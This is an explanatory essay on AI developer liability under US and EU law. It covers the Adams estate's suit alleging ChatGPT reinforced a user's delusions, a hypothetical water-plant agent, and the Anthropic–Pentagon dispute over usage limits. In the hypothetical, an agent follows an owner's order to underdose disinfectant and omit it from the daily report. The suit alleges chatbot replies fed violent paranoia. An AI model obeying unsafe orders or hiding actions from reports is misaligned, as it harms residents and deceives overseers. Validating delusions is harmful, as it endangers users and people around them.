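A deliberate crime by somebody else often ends the defendant's responsibility, because courts treat it as a new cause that supersedes the earlier carelessness. But under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, the crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime made the conduct negligent. In 1970, for example, a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let security decline.

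An AI developer is in a similar position to the landlord if it knows that people use its model for a particular crime and has a practical way to prevent that use. The developer is in a better legal position if a user hides his purpose and every request looks ordinary.

A lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft tests how far this reasoning extends. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued both companies in a California court. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid delusions about his mother, and it claims negligence and defective design. To win on negligence, it would have to persuade the court that violence against another person was a foreseeable result of the chatbot's behavior, so that the killing did not break the chain of responsibility.

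These are allegations, and the case differs from phishing because the estate claims that the chatbot's own replies contributed to the danger, whereas a model can write a phishing email with no sign that anything is wrong. A win for the estate would therefore do little to settle whether a developer is liable to the victims of a well-disguised fraud.

Some states have also passed laws that apply before any harm occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks these rules.

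### A water plant with a dishonest owner

Suppose a firm adapts a general-purpose AI agent to control disinfection at water plants. The instructions forbid any dose below the legal minimum. To save money, a plant's owner orders a lower dose and tells the agent to leave it out of the daily report. The agent obeys, and residents fall ill.

| Party | EU AI Act | EU product liability | US negligence |
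|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the model is in that class; give the firm basic information | Compensate residents if the model was a defective component | Take reasonable care against foreseeable harm |
| Firm that adapted it | As provider, assess foreseeable misuse and design against it | Compensate residents if the finished agent was defective | Take reasonable precautions against a predictable abuse |
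| Plant owner | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs | Usually nothing, unless he substantially modified the product and supplied it to others | Compensate residents, and face possible prosecution |

The owner is clearly at fault under any law that judges his conduct. The firm's liability depends on whether it should have expected an owner to cut corners. It probably should have, because saving money is a common motive, and the agent could have enforced the minimum dose whatever the owner said.

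Hand's formula shows why the developer might escape liability in the United States. Suppose it would cost the firm $50,000 to build in a minimum dose, there is a one in 500 chance that some owner will give such an order, and the resulting illness would do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $200,000, so the firm was negligent to omit the precaution. The developer could have trained the model to refuse every request to reduce a chemical dose, but this would also have obstructed hospitals, farms and factories. If that burden comes to $5 million, 25 times the expected loss at the water plants, the developer was not negligent.

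But the developer's precaution would protect people everywhere the model runs, while the firm's protects only people who drink the water. If the same refusal would prevent an equal expected loss in more than 25 products, the formula would count against the developer too, though a court that looked only at the water plant would miss this.

### Who sets the conditions on military use?

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved a deployer with far more power than the plant's owner. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2026, describes how it began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn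 2025, the department demanded a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's argument was partly about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance with Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

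The department held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February 2026 that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

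Anthropic has the stronger case on reliability. A developer that has tested its model knows how it fails, and European law expects a provider to say which uses its model is not meant for. The argument about outdated surveillance law is a political judgement, and the department can reply that elected legislators should make it. But the department differs from an ordinary deployer because it belongs to the government that interprets and enforces much of the law that determines which uses are "lawful".

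Anthropic's restrictions on the department's use of Claude were weaker than a veto. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The version for national security customers included a monitor that recorded risk scores for users' requests, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

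The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

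A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on a related order. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts applied different statutes. The statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not fit a supplier openly enforcing its contract. The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The judges held, by two votes to one, that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation under that statute.

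The US federal court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar the company from the rest of the government.

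Taken literally, this reading could cover any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests, as all the leading companies do. The department would then be choosing suppliers by how much it trusted them. Its fear that a supplier might secretly alter a model has some basis, because backdoors are hard to detect, but a supplier that accepts every condition could do the same.

Each side could refuse the other's terms. The courts disagreed over what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, and neither decided whose conditions should prevail. A developer's conditions restrain the state only if rival developers impose similar ones, because a department that wants fewer limits can buy from another developer.

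In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).
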